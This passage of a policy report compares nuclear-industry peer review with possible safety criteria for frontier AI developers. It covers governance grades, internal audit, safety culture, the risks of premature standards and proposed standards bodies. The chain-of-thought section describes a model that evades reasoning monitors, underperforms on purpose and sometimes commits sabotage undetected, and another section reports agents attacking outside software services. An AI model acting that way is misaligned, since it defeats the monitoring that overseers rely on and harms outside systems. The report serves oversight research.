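The best-known comparison of developers' governance is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts used it to grade each company in six domains. The governance domain has four indicators: the company's legal structure and mandate, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, how good that policy is, and whether staff seem able to report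 concerns safely.

In the Future of Life Institute's assessment, Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These differences are large enough to suggest that governance criteria can separate developers, but the grades partly measure how much each company discloses. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only one of the four that failed on governance to do so. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

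The grading method has further weaknesses. Panellists chose their own weights for the indicators, not every panellist graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the panellists agreed. The report describes OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C+ in its text and a C in its table. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models for others to download, but it could still have a whistleblowing policy.

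Whistleblowing policies have become somewhat easier to examine. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), it did so after press reports about its very restrictive non-disparagement terms, which limit what people may say about the company. But a good policy is not enough. In 2026, the index's panel considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

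The index bases its assessment of whether employees feel safe speaking up on leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. Its questionnaire goes to the companies rather than to individual employees. A review body with access to staff could survey them anonymously and learn more about how safe they feel than any outside panel could.

Public letters and resignations are the nearest equivalent to the concerns that nuclear workers take to the NRC. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers to allow criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. Such letters can reveal a problem that managers have ignored. But the number of letters and resignations is a poor measure of culture, because a company with none may have resolved complaints internally or frightened people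 into silence. People also resign over strategy, pay or politics. Reviewers would learn more from confidential interviews with former employees, provided the company released them from any agreement not to talk.

Outsiders can partly see who has the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its safety advisory group. It found no clear indication of which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Some people would defend giving an executive the final say, since somebody has to weigh safety against other considerations and answer for the result. A review body doesn't have to settle that argument to ask who has used the authority, who overruled them and whether the board heard about it.

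### Internal audit

Large companies use internal auditors to check whether managers follow the company's own rules. The auditors examine the company's controls and report to its board, so the executives whose work they examine cannot easily bury the results. Internal auditing has been a profession since the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work at an AI developer.

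Gomez and colleagues divide audits into those of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits examine the source of the danger directly, but they need scarce specialists, and their results become outdated quickly as people find new ways round a model's safeguards. System audits cover matters such as access control and incident response, and existing security auditors can do much of the work. Governance audits examine who decides on a release, how staff escalate a problem and when managers override a control. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be the cheapest and the slowest to become outdated. The second expectation may be optimistic, given how often Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy.

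One reason to start is that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, but lets them choose how. When the paper appeared in December 2025, there was little evidence that any developer's outside assurance covered governance or compliance with its own safety framework. Developers mostly commissioned tests of particular models and held security certificates.

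The design choices in the paper suggest fairly concrete criteria:

| Criterion | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The head of audit reports to the board | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss that person |
| The board approves a plan based on the company's main risks | Whether the plan covers release decisions and overrides, and which audits managers postponed |
| Auditors can see what they need | Requests that managers refused or delayed |
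| Audits keep up with development | The dates of audits beside the dates of releases |
| Managers act on the findings | A sample of old findings and the evidence that somebody fixed them |

Choosing how often to audit is difficult. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its release process once a year would make about three releases between audits. It discusses quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives, but more frequent audits take more of the safety staff's time.

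Companies must also decide who audits them. Employees pose less of a security risk than an outside firm but may be less independent, particularly in a company dominated by its founder. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls what each may see. This would also reduce the risk of peer reviewers from rival companies learning trade secrets, because the company's own auditors could examine the most sensitive material and the reviewers could then assess the auditors' work.

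No AI developer has shown that internal audit prevents serious harm, and the paper's comparison of the options rests on judgement. Internal audit may still help, because a board that hears only from its executives is unlikely to find out when they bypass a safeguard.

### Which traits carry over?

Most of the nuclear traits would apply to AI developers with only minor changes in wording. A developer can reward managers for safe decisions, encourage differing opinions, protect people who raise concerns, fix the problems they report and learn from incidents elsewhere. INPO calls for a questioning attitude because complex technologies can fail in unpredictable ways, which is at least as true of AI as of reactors.

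The traits on decision-making and work processes, along with one attribute of a questioning attitude, are harder to transfer because they assume things that a power plant has and a research laboratory often lacks:

| What INPO expects | What it assumes | A possible version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operators put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens | A known safe state | For each type of work, the developer decides in advance what to shut off, and tests that doing so works |
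| People stop when conditions are uncertain | Uncertainty is unusual | Researchers write down before an experiment which results would make them stop |
| People determine that an action is safe before proceeding | Somebody can determine this | Whoever wants to proceed has to produce the evidence and state what it leaves unknown |
| The organisation keeps equipment within its design margins | Engineers can calculate the margins | No direct equivalent yet for what a model can do |
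| People follow procedures | A good procedure exists | Staff follow fixed procedures for access, containment and records, and record departures from research plans |

The safe state for an AI model depends on what the model is doing, so no criterion can define a single safe state for every case. Reactor operators know what to do after a shutdown, when the reactor still needs cooling, and pausing a training run is probably just as well understood. But stopping an agent halfway through a change to a customer's systems could leave those systems broken, and withdrawing a model that hospitals use might itself cause harm.

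A laboratory that stopped whenever its researchers were uncertain would do no research, so staff would learn to ignore a literal copy of INPO's attribute. Stopping conditions written in advance keep most of the attribute's value. They make it harder for a team to reinterpret an alarming result, and a reviewer can compare what the team wrote with what it did.

The burden of proof is the most important thing to preserve and the hardest to apply. AISI considered the science of evaluation too young to certify a model as safe, so INPO's rule, read strictly, would block the release of any frontier model. Some people would welcome that, but a peer-review criterion shouldn't impose such a ban implicitly. Reviewers can still learn where the burden lay in practice from the records of a release meeting, which should show whether executives asked the safety team to prove the model was dangerous or asked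 the product team to show that the risk was acceptable.

### The risk of rewarding good presentation

Culture criteria may favour companies that are good at talking about safety. Staff know they are supposed to say safety comes first, and a company can easily train them to say it. In the nuclear survey, statements about one's own responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", received an average of 6.54 out of 7, but that factor had no significant correlation with most of the performance measures. AI companies have even more practice in public relations than power plants. According to the 2026 index, leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct.

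Reviewers can reduce the risk of being misled by a staged safety culture if they examine past decisions, because a convincing record of these is much harder to fake than interview answers are to rehearse. They might choose one release that the company delayed and one that went ahead despite an objection, read the messages from the time, and interview the person who objected without a manager present. They could then check whether that person still had the same job and whether anyone's bonus had depended on the release date. Some staging would be harmless, because a working channel for raising concerns is useful even if the company set it up only to impress reviewers.

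A weak safety culture can survive years of peer review. INPO had been evaluating US plants for two decades when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor at Fukushima, whose operator belonged to WANO. Reviewers from the same industry may share the assumptions they ought to question. Reviewers from AI companies who all believe their companies must move quickly might not notice when a developer has moved too quickly, so a review team should probably include someone from another hazardous industry.

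Finding a weak culture is also easier than repairing it. A literature review for the NRC called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen their safety cultures. A reviewer who reports that engineers are afraid to speak up can recommend protection from retaliation, but should be cautious about predicting how soon that will make them less afraid.

### Verdicts on culture

| Practice | Verdict | What reviewers could ask for now |
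|---|---|---|
| Channels for raising concerns | Provisional, and close to settled | A sample of past concerns, what the company did, and what happened to the people who raised them |
| Internal audit | Provisional | The reporting line, the audit plan, refused requests and old findings |
| Authority to stop a release | Provisional | Who holds it, who can overrule them, and past uses |
| Staff surveys | Provisional for following one company over time; contested for ranking companies | The same questions each year, put to a random sample by an outside body |
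| An overall grade for culture | Contested | A written account of strengths and weaknesses |

Channels for raising concerns are best suited to benchmarking because hardly anyone disputes that staff should be able to report danger safely, and two teams that read the same case files should usually reach similar findings. The assessment of stopping authority covers only whether it exists and works, and when a company should use it remains contested.

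A review body could test whether culture scores predict anything in AI by comparing teams instead of companies. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Dov Zohar did this within one manufacturing company. Zohar found that a work group's safety climate, its shared perception of how much safety mattered, predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Five developers with a dozen teams each would provide 60 groups, nearly as many as the 63 nuclear sites. The surveys could begin immediately, but the developers would also need to agree on what counts as a near miss.

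## Would writing criteria now freeze immature or contested practice?

Of the practices examined so far, only the ordinary controls on model weights are settled. Most of the others are provisional, so a review body that started now would mainly write criteria for methods that developers may soon replace. Developers might then keep using those methods to meet the criteria. Criteria can also do harm in other ways, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

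### How a criterion can do harm

A visiting team can examine only part of a developer's work. Managers learn which part, and if a good result brings praise or customers, they move staff to that part from work that nobody examines. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a fixed wage can produce better work than a bonus for the measured tasks.

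Heart surgery provides some of the best evidence. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared these states with others and found that hospitals and surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, while very ill patients did worse. The utilities that manipulated their maintenance backlogs in the 1980s responded to the same kind of pressure.

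This does little harm when what reviewers measure is nearly the same as the goal. A developer that rehearses for a timed shutdown drill gets better at stopping its agents. Reviewers can also leave the result out of any grade and choose their samples after they arrive, so managers don't know in advance where to concentrate.

Criteria can also make developers converge on one method, though this takes longer. A developer that uses the method a criterion describes passes more easily than one that has to justify a different method. New staff learn the approved method, suppliers build tools for it, and after a few years the alternatives look worse partly because nobody has practised them. Any flaw in the approved method then affects every developer.

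The nuclear industry may have settled on a reactor design too early. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that water-cooled reactors came to dominate partly because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines, which gave them a head start over designs that might have been better in the long run. This happened without any written criterion, and economists disagree about how common such lock-in is. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) found little good evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the textbook example, is worse than its best-known rival. Lock-in is strongest for products that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as telephone networks. A sandbox works just as well if no other company has one like it, so the theory only partly supports the worry that criteria would freeze safety practice.

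Criteria need not cause convergence if reviewers accept other ways of reaching the same result. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice recognise, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a more efficient method with equal or better safety outcomes should count as an advance and be considered for wider use. But the developer has to demonstrate those outcomes, which is hard where nobody can measure them well.

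**False assurance** mostly affects people outside the company. Reviewers examine part of its work and find it good. Customers, regulators or the company's own board then assume the rest is good too and relax their own checks, so the company may end up under less scrutiny than before the review. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, a few weeks after auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions.

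The US nuclear regulator may be taking a similar risk. According to Camacho, NRC chair Ho Nieh has justified plans that include fewer plant inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. Nieh also described INPO's process as far more intrusive than anything the NRC does, so his confidence may be reasonable. But the case for fewer inspections then depends partly on reports the public cannot read. False assurance is less likely if reviewers state what they did not examine and regulators keep doing their own checks whatever the reviewers find.

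Finally, revision can lag behind the technology. Before a review body replaces an outdated criterion, somebody has to notice the problem, draft new wording, persuade the members to accept it and retrain the reviewers. Meanwhile, developers spend effort on the old requirement.

The EU's AI Act shows how soon a written criterion can start to go out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By July 2025, about a year after the Act came into force, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter were warning that this threshold might soon capture far more than the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency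 updates in rare cases.

It matters little if criteria lag behind practice where practice changes slowly. Wording can also help criteria stay current. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, a phrase that never becomes outdated, but reviewers then have to agree on what the state of the art is.

### The case of written reasoning

A safeguard that many researchers favoured in 2025 shows how these problems could arise in AI. A reasoning model works through a problem in text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers use another model to read this text and flag signs of planned misbehaviour.

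There are good theoretical reasons to expect this to work. In a Transformer, the standard design for such models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. Reasoning too long to fit within those layers has to continue through the text the model writes. The model therefore needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may do so without needing to, and could stop.

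*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more investment in monitoring models' written reasoning but called the method fragile. Its roughly 40 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and several research groups. The paper noted that misbehaving models often wrote down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack". In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In August 2026 OpenAI was expanding this kind of monitoring in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

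On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in its reasoning, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

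A review body could have worded a criterion on this subject in several ways in 2025:

| Possible wording in 2025 | Probable result for OpenAI in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer monitors the written reasoning of its agents | A clear pass, because OpenAI had just expanded its monitoring |
| The model's reasoning reaches a set score for readability | Possibly a pass, with an incentive to train the reasoning to look good |
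| The developer uses only designs that need written reasoning for long problems | A dispute over how far Astra's design departs from this |
| The developer measures how well each monitor it relies on catches misbehaviour, including by a model that tries to evade it, and shows what other safeguards cover the gaps | A measured decline, and a question about what OpenAI did in response |

The wording about monitoring agents would have created false assurance. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour by one year's model and 60% by the next year's (these figures are invented). The developer monitors every run in both years and passes both times, but the share of misbehaviour the monitor misses has risen from 10% to 40%.

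A required readability score could have made monitoring worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", because the text may then stop matching what the model does. In that case, the training that earned the model a good score would also have stopped the monitor from working. The Forum still wants standard tests that score monitorability, and wants developers to consider the results when making decisions. That is sensible as long as nobody trains the model to raise the score.

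A rule about model design would have addressed only part of the difficulty of monitoring a model's reasoning. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that part of Astra passes information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that OpenAI had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to design.

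Later research at OpenAI partly supports him. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links some design changes to a better ability to reason without writing. But models that predict text better are also better at this, and training by trial and error can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. A developer that kept strictly to the old design could therefore still have seen its monitoring weaken.

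A strict rule might also have prevented improvements. Korbak and colleagues thought that rewarding a model for good reasoning steps could plausibly make it much safer, even if its reasoning became somewhat less trustworthy as evidence. They warned that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its current form could hinder such methods.

The wording about measurement would probably have survived. It names no particular monitor, so it would still apply if developers replaced written reasoning with something better. Nor is it merely a product of hindsight, since in July 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release, "unless and until" the tests demonstrably lost their value for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker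 describes measuring monitorability and using the results as two of the few policies without significant downsides.

Even this criterion would have had weaknesses. Korbak and colleagues didn't know how much monitorability was enough, and OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect. A developer that expected a lower grade for reporting a decline might also test less thoroughly. Reviewers would have to treat OpenAI's disclosure as a strength while asking hard questions about its content.

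The EU's Code of Practice, finished in 2025, lists transparency into a model's reasoning as one possible safeguard, alongside options such as filtering the training data, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Astra doesn't make the Code obsolete, because the Code never required this transparency, but that also means a developer can comply without it. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) adds that the Code turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting on monitorability into a filing with the EU's AI Office. The EU therefore already has part of the better-worded criterion, though developers report the results to a regulator and not to each other.

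### "Too early" for new reactors

The nuclear industry is having a similar debate about timing. Dozens of organisations, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build reactors that differ from the large conventional plants INPO knows best. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully to INPO's framework. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty told Camacho that Aalo first wanted to understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and would meanwhile keep using good practices from INPO and elsewhere. Deep Fission and Last Energy also made no commitment but did not rule it out, while Oklo hoped to join INPO's programme for suppliers within the year.

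Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the newcomers are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly contribute to that. They also haven't seen the gains in reliability that persuaded the established utilities, since most have never built a reactor.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO's executive vice president says it is understandable that reactor developers want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so it can talk to them.

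Place's main answer is that much of INPO's knowledge concerns people, who can make mistakes in any plant. The equipment outside the reactor is often similar too. INPO has some experience to support this. Through WANO's Atlanta centre, its staff visit the gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay in China several times a year, and they helped the plant move from construction to operation. INPO is also adapting how it accredits training and has a committee through which newcomers can influence its methods. It had not yet decided what support to give reactors in the federal pilot programme. Place also argues that newcomers cannot treat their safety as a private matter, because a serious event at any plant would create problems for the whole industry.

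In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It had started building its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming only that April and planned to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Its membership shows that a company with an unfamiliar design can see enough value in INPO to join years before it operates a reactor, though one new member doesn't prove that INPO's criteria suit a sodium-cooled design.

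Aalo's concern about timing is reasonable, since a company that adopts INPO's framework before the NRC settles its rules may have to redo some of the work. But Aalo already uses some of INPO's practices, so it objects to committing to the whole framework. An AI developer could similarly accept early criteria on training, access and reporting but refuse to let reviewers grade it on tests that nobody fully trusts.

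### What waiting costs

Supporters of early criteria can point out that weak practice continues unseen while an industry waits to understand it better. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how reports of agent incidents at several developers emerged after the attack on Hugging Face, although some of the incidents had happened earlier. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and independent researchers discovered this only recently. If a reviewer had asked OpenAI in June to search its logs for agents that had reached outside systems, the search might have uncovered the May attack in time for OpenAI to check its other test environments, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the July attack.

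Waiting can also prevent a practice from maturing. Nobody can measure whether two review teams agree until both have the same text to apply. Developers may keep using "near miss" or "safeguard" in different senses for years because nothing forces them to compare definitions. On this view, a draft criterion is partly a research tool, and INPO used its drafts this way when it rewrote its procedures between visits.

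Companies also can't easily pool experience if they record it differently. Place told Gallier that all the plants INPO deals with, including those abroad, had begun reporting the same data only about three years earlier. He called the resulting comparison "incredibly important" for showing progress and finding where work remained. If plants that had cooperated for decades still gained from common definitions, AI developers that have barely started to cooperate probably have more to gain.

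Most importantly, practice will keep changing while a review body waits. The technique that OpenAI used in part of Astra can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies that Kahn cites. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes a model harder for rivals to copy. Competitors therefore have strong commercial reasons to go further than OpenAI did, regardless of the effect on monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, "to arrest the slide into oblivion" or, better, to start a race to the top. He wanted careful technical specifications as well as political will. If the industry waits until it agrees on how to protect monitorability, that safeguard may already be gone.

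This is a strong case for writing criteria, but it doesn't show that any particular wording will help. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted, when the Code had only just appeared, that its concrete standards would shift developers towards safer practices. A criterion that merely required monitoring would not have protected what Kokotajlo wants to protect.

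### When waiting is better

Economists who study standards see a risk that setting one too early may commit an industry to a poor method, while waiting too long lets companies settle on different methods that are expensive to abandon. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) showed that companies can also get stuck with an old standard they would all like to leave, because each is unsure whether the others will follow. A review body could reduce that problem by having all its members switch at once.

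The value of waiting depends on how hard a decision is to reverse and how much people will learn in the meantime. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that a criterion brings a benefit b each year if it is right, and that there is a probability p that it is wrong. Waiting T years would settle the question. If the review body starts now and the criterion is wrong, it does harm h each year for the L years until the body replaces it, and the change then costs K. Starting now is better if

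(1 − p) × b × T > p × (h × L + K)

The left side is the benefit that developers would lose by waiting for a criterion that was right all along. The right side is the expected cost of starting with a wrong one. The two are equal when

p = bT / (bT + hL + K)

If the chance of being wrong is higher than this, the review body should wait. With b set at 1 and the other figures invented for illustration, the limit varies greatly:

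| Situation | T | h | L | K | Highest acceptable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded criterion, replaced after two years | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| Ungraded criterion, replaced after three months | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Graded criterion, but research will settle the question in six months | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| Graded criterion, where a mistaken pass does ten times the harm | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9% |

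A review body can therefore start with a criterion that is more likely wrong than right, provided it can replace the criterion quickly and nobody's grade depends on it. In the model, people learn just as much by waiting as by starting. If they would learn only by using the criterion, T becomes very long and there is no reason to wait. In the model, harm also stops when the body corrects its mistake. But a release that goes ahead because of a mistaken pass could do damage that no later revision would undo, so the 9% figure may be too generous.

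The model supports writing criteria now for slow-changing practices. Removing departing staff's access to model weights is very unlikely to turn out to be a mistake, and protecting staff who raise concerns is nearly as safe. A two-year review cycle would be fast enough, because these practices will still matter when it ends.

A criterion for a fast-changing practice, such as one that names a particular sandbox, benchmark or monitor, is likely to be wrong within two years. A review body should either leave it out or keep it ungraded and review it every few months. When the claim is that a model is safe, or that it falls below a dangerous threshold, a mistaken pass could also do great harm. Reviewers should wait before certifying such claims, but they can ask for the evidence immediately.

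The same approach would have suited written reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere were going to study which methods worked with or without a review body. A body that started in 2025 could have left the choice of method to those researchers and asked every developer for its measurements.

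## Who is drafting criteria now, and what could a first set contain?

In the second half of 2026, several people and organisations began working on common rules for frontier AI. A review body could take much of the text of its first criteria from their published plans, although those plans do not involve companies' staff visiting one another as peers.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. It would encourage developers to publish model cards, keep strong internal security, vet key staff and fund enough safety research, and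 would also write tests for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.

The tests would become binding in two steps. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its procedure was "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis suggests updating the tests quarterly initially and retiring any that become outdated or too easy. Later the body would write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

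A reviewer could already check most of the practices Hassabis wants to encourage. The compulsory pass is much more ambitious because it would certify that a model is safe enough to release, and evaluators do not yet agree on how to judge that from test scores. He sensibly makes the pass conditional but does not explain what would show that the procedure works. His list of things to test for includes human-readable reasoning. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor, so the body would have had to reconsider that item before its second quarterly update.

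The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objected to the voluntary stage: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." INPO gained its influence over utilities without legal power, which suggests that he overstates the weakness of voluntary compliance.

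### The companies' own body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a version of Hassabis's idea. In September, etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported that their working group had met several times since July and that Altman thought the leading developers should go ahead even without the US government's support. By late September the companies planned to do so, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

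The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, summarizing The Information's report, describes the aim as turning the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself. They also had not announced what it could do if a member fell short, or how it would revise its standards.

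The comparison with FINRA is weaker because FINRA has a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission must generally approve FINRA's rules and can also discipline brokers itself. INPO has no such supervisor, but the NRC inspects the same plants and can shut them down. The planned body would have neither kind of government oversight, at least at first. Its standards might still be good, but nobody outside the industry could force it to change a bad one.

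Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to the body for a related reason. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he instead wants the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry.

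Gomez has an interest in the outcome because Cohere's safety framework received the lowest of SaferAI's twelve scores, so a common standard might require more changes from Cohere than from its larger competitors. But his concern is reasonable. A criterion that required 50 full-time security staff, for example, would cost a large developer little and might drive out a small one without making either safer. A criterion about results, such as how quickly staff repair a known flaw, is harder to use against small developers.

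Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy suggest a structural remedy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a body on FINRA's model could work but see five unresolved problems:

- Industry funding may compromise the body's independence.
- Its findings may be national secrets, and its access to every developer would make it a target for spies.
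- Foreign governments and the public may not accept its authority.
- It needs guaranteed access to models and enough people able to test them.
- There is no settled science of assessment, and a certificate issued on one day may not hold for a system that keeps changing.

They treat these problems as design requirements, not as reasons to delay. Their first recommendation is to separate three jobs, in both structure and funding: writing specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Industry could fund the tools, but only neutral money from outside the industry should fund the specifications. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

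INPO would fail this test, since utilities paid for it and agreed to its criteria. That was less of a problem because the NRC set the legal minimum separately. In AI, criteria written without the companies' staff could be impractical, because most of the people who know how the work is done are at the companies. A review body could let company engineers propose and criticise wording but leave the final decision to people the industry doesn't pay.

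### Best practice from a government institute, and a proposed limit

AISI set out its own programme on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers and others on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. It does not seek to impose requirements, but the results "could later inform formal technical standards". *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the publication as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation.

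This is the least binding of the plans, which may suit practices that are still changing. AISI took a similar approach when it published recommended practices for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template for developers to fill in. A template makes answers easier to compare without prescribing their content.

AISI has to rely on persuasion because it cannot legally compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. For a time the Trump administration kept the newest models from testing bodies outside the United States. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British government also plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious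 incidents and near misses. This would require a legal definition of a near miss, which AISI's work could inform.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something much firmer. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits on capability, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

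perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The choice has some basis, since OpenAI has found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

Comparing perplexity across companies would take care, because their models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 125. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has 8^(100/125), or about 5.3. The second would seem more capable and might cross a limit that the first did not. Measuring per character on a common secret text would remove most of this problem. Even then, perplexity would indicate what a model can do but would not help a reviewer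 judge how well its developer works.

### How much confidence a review can give

When a reviewer reports that a developer's safeguards work, the reader needs to know whether the reviewer tested them or accepted the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for this. They want independent auditors with secure access to confidential information to verify developers' claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is:

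| Level | What the auditors rely on | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
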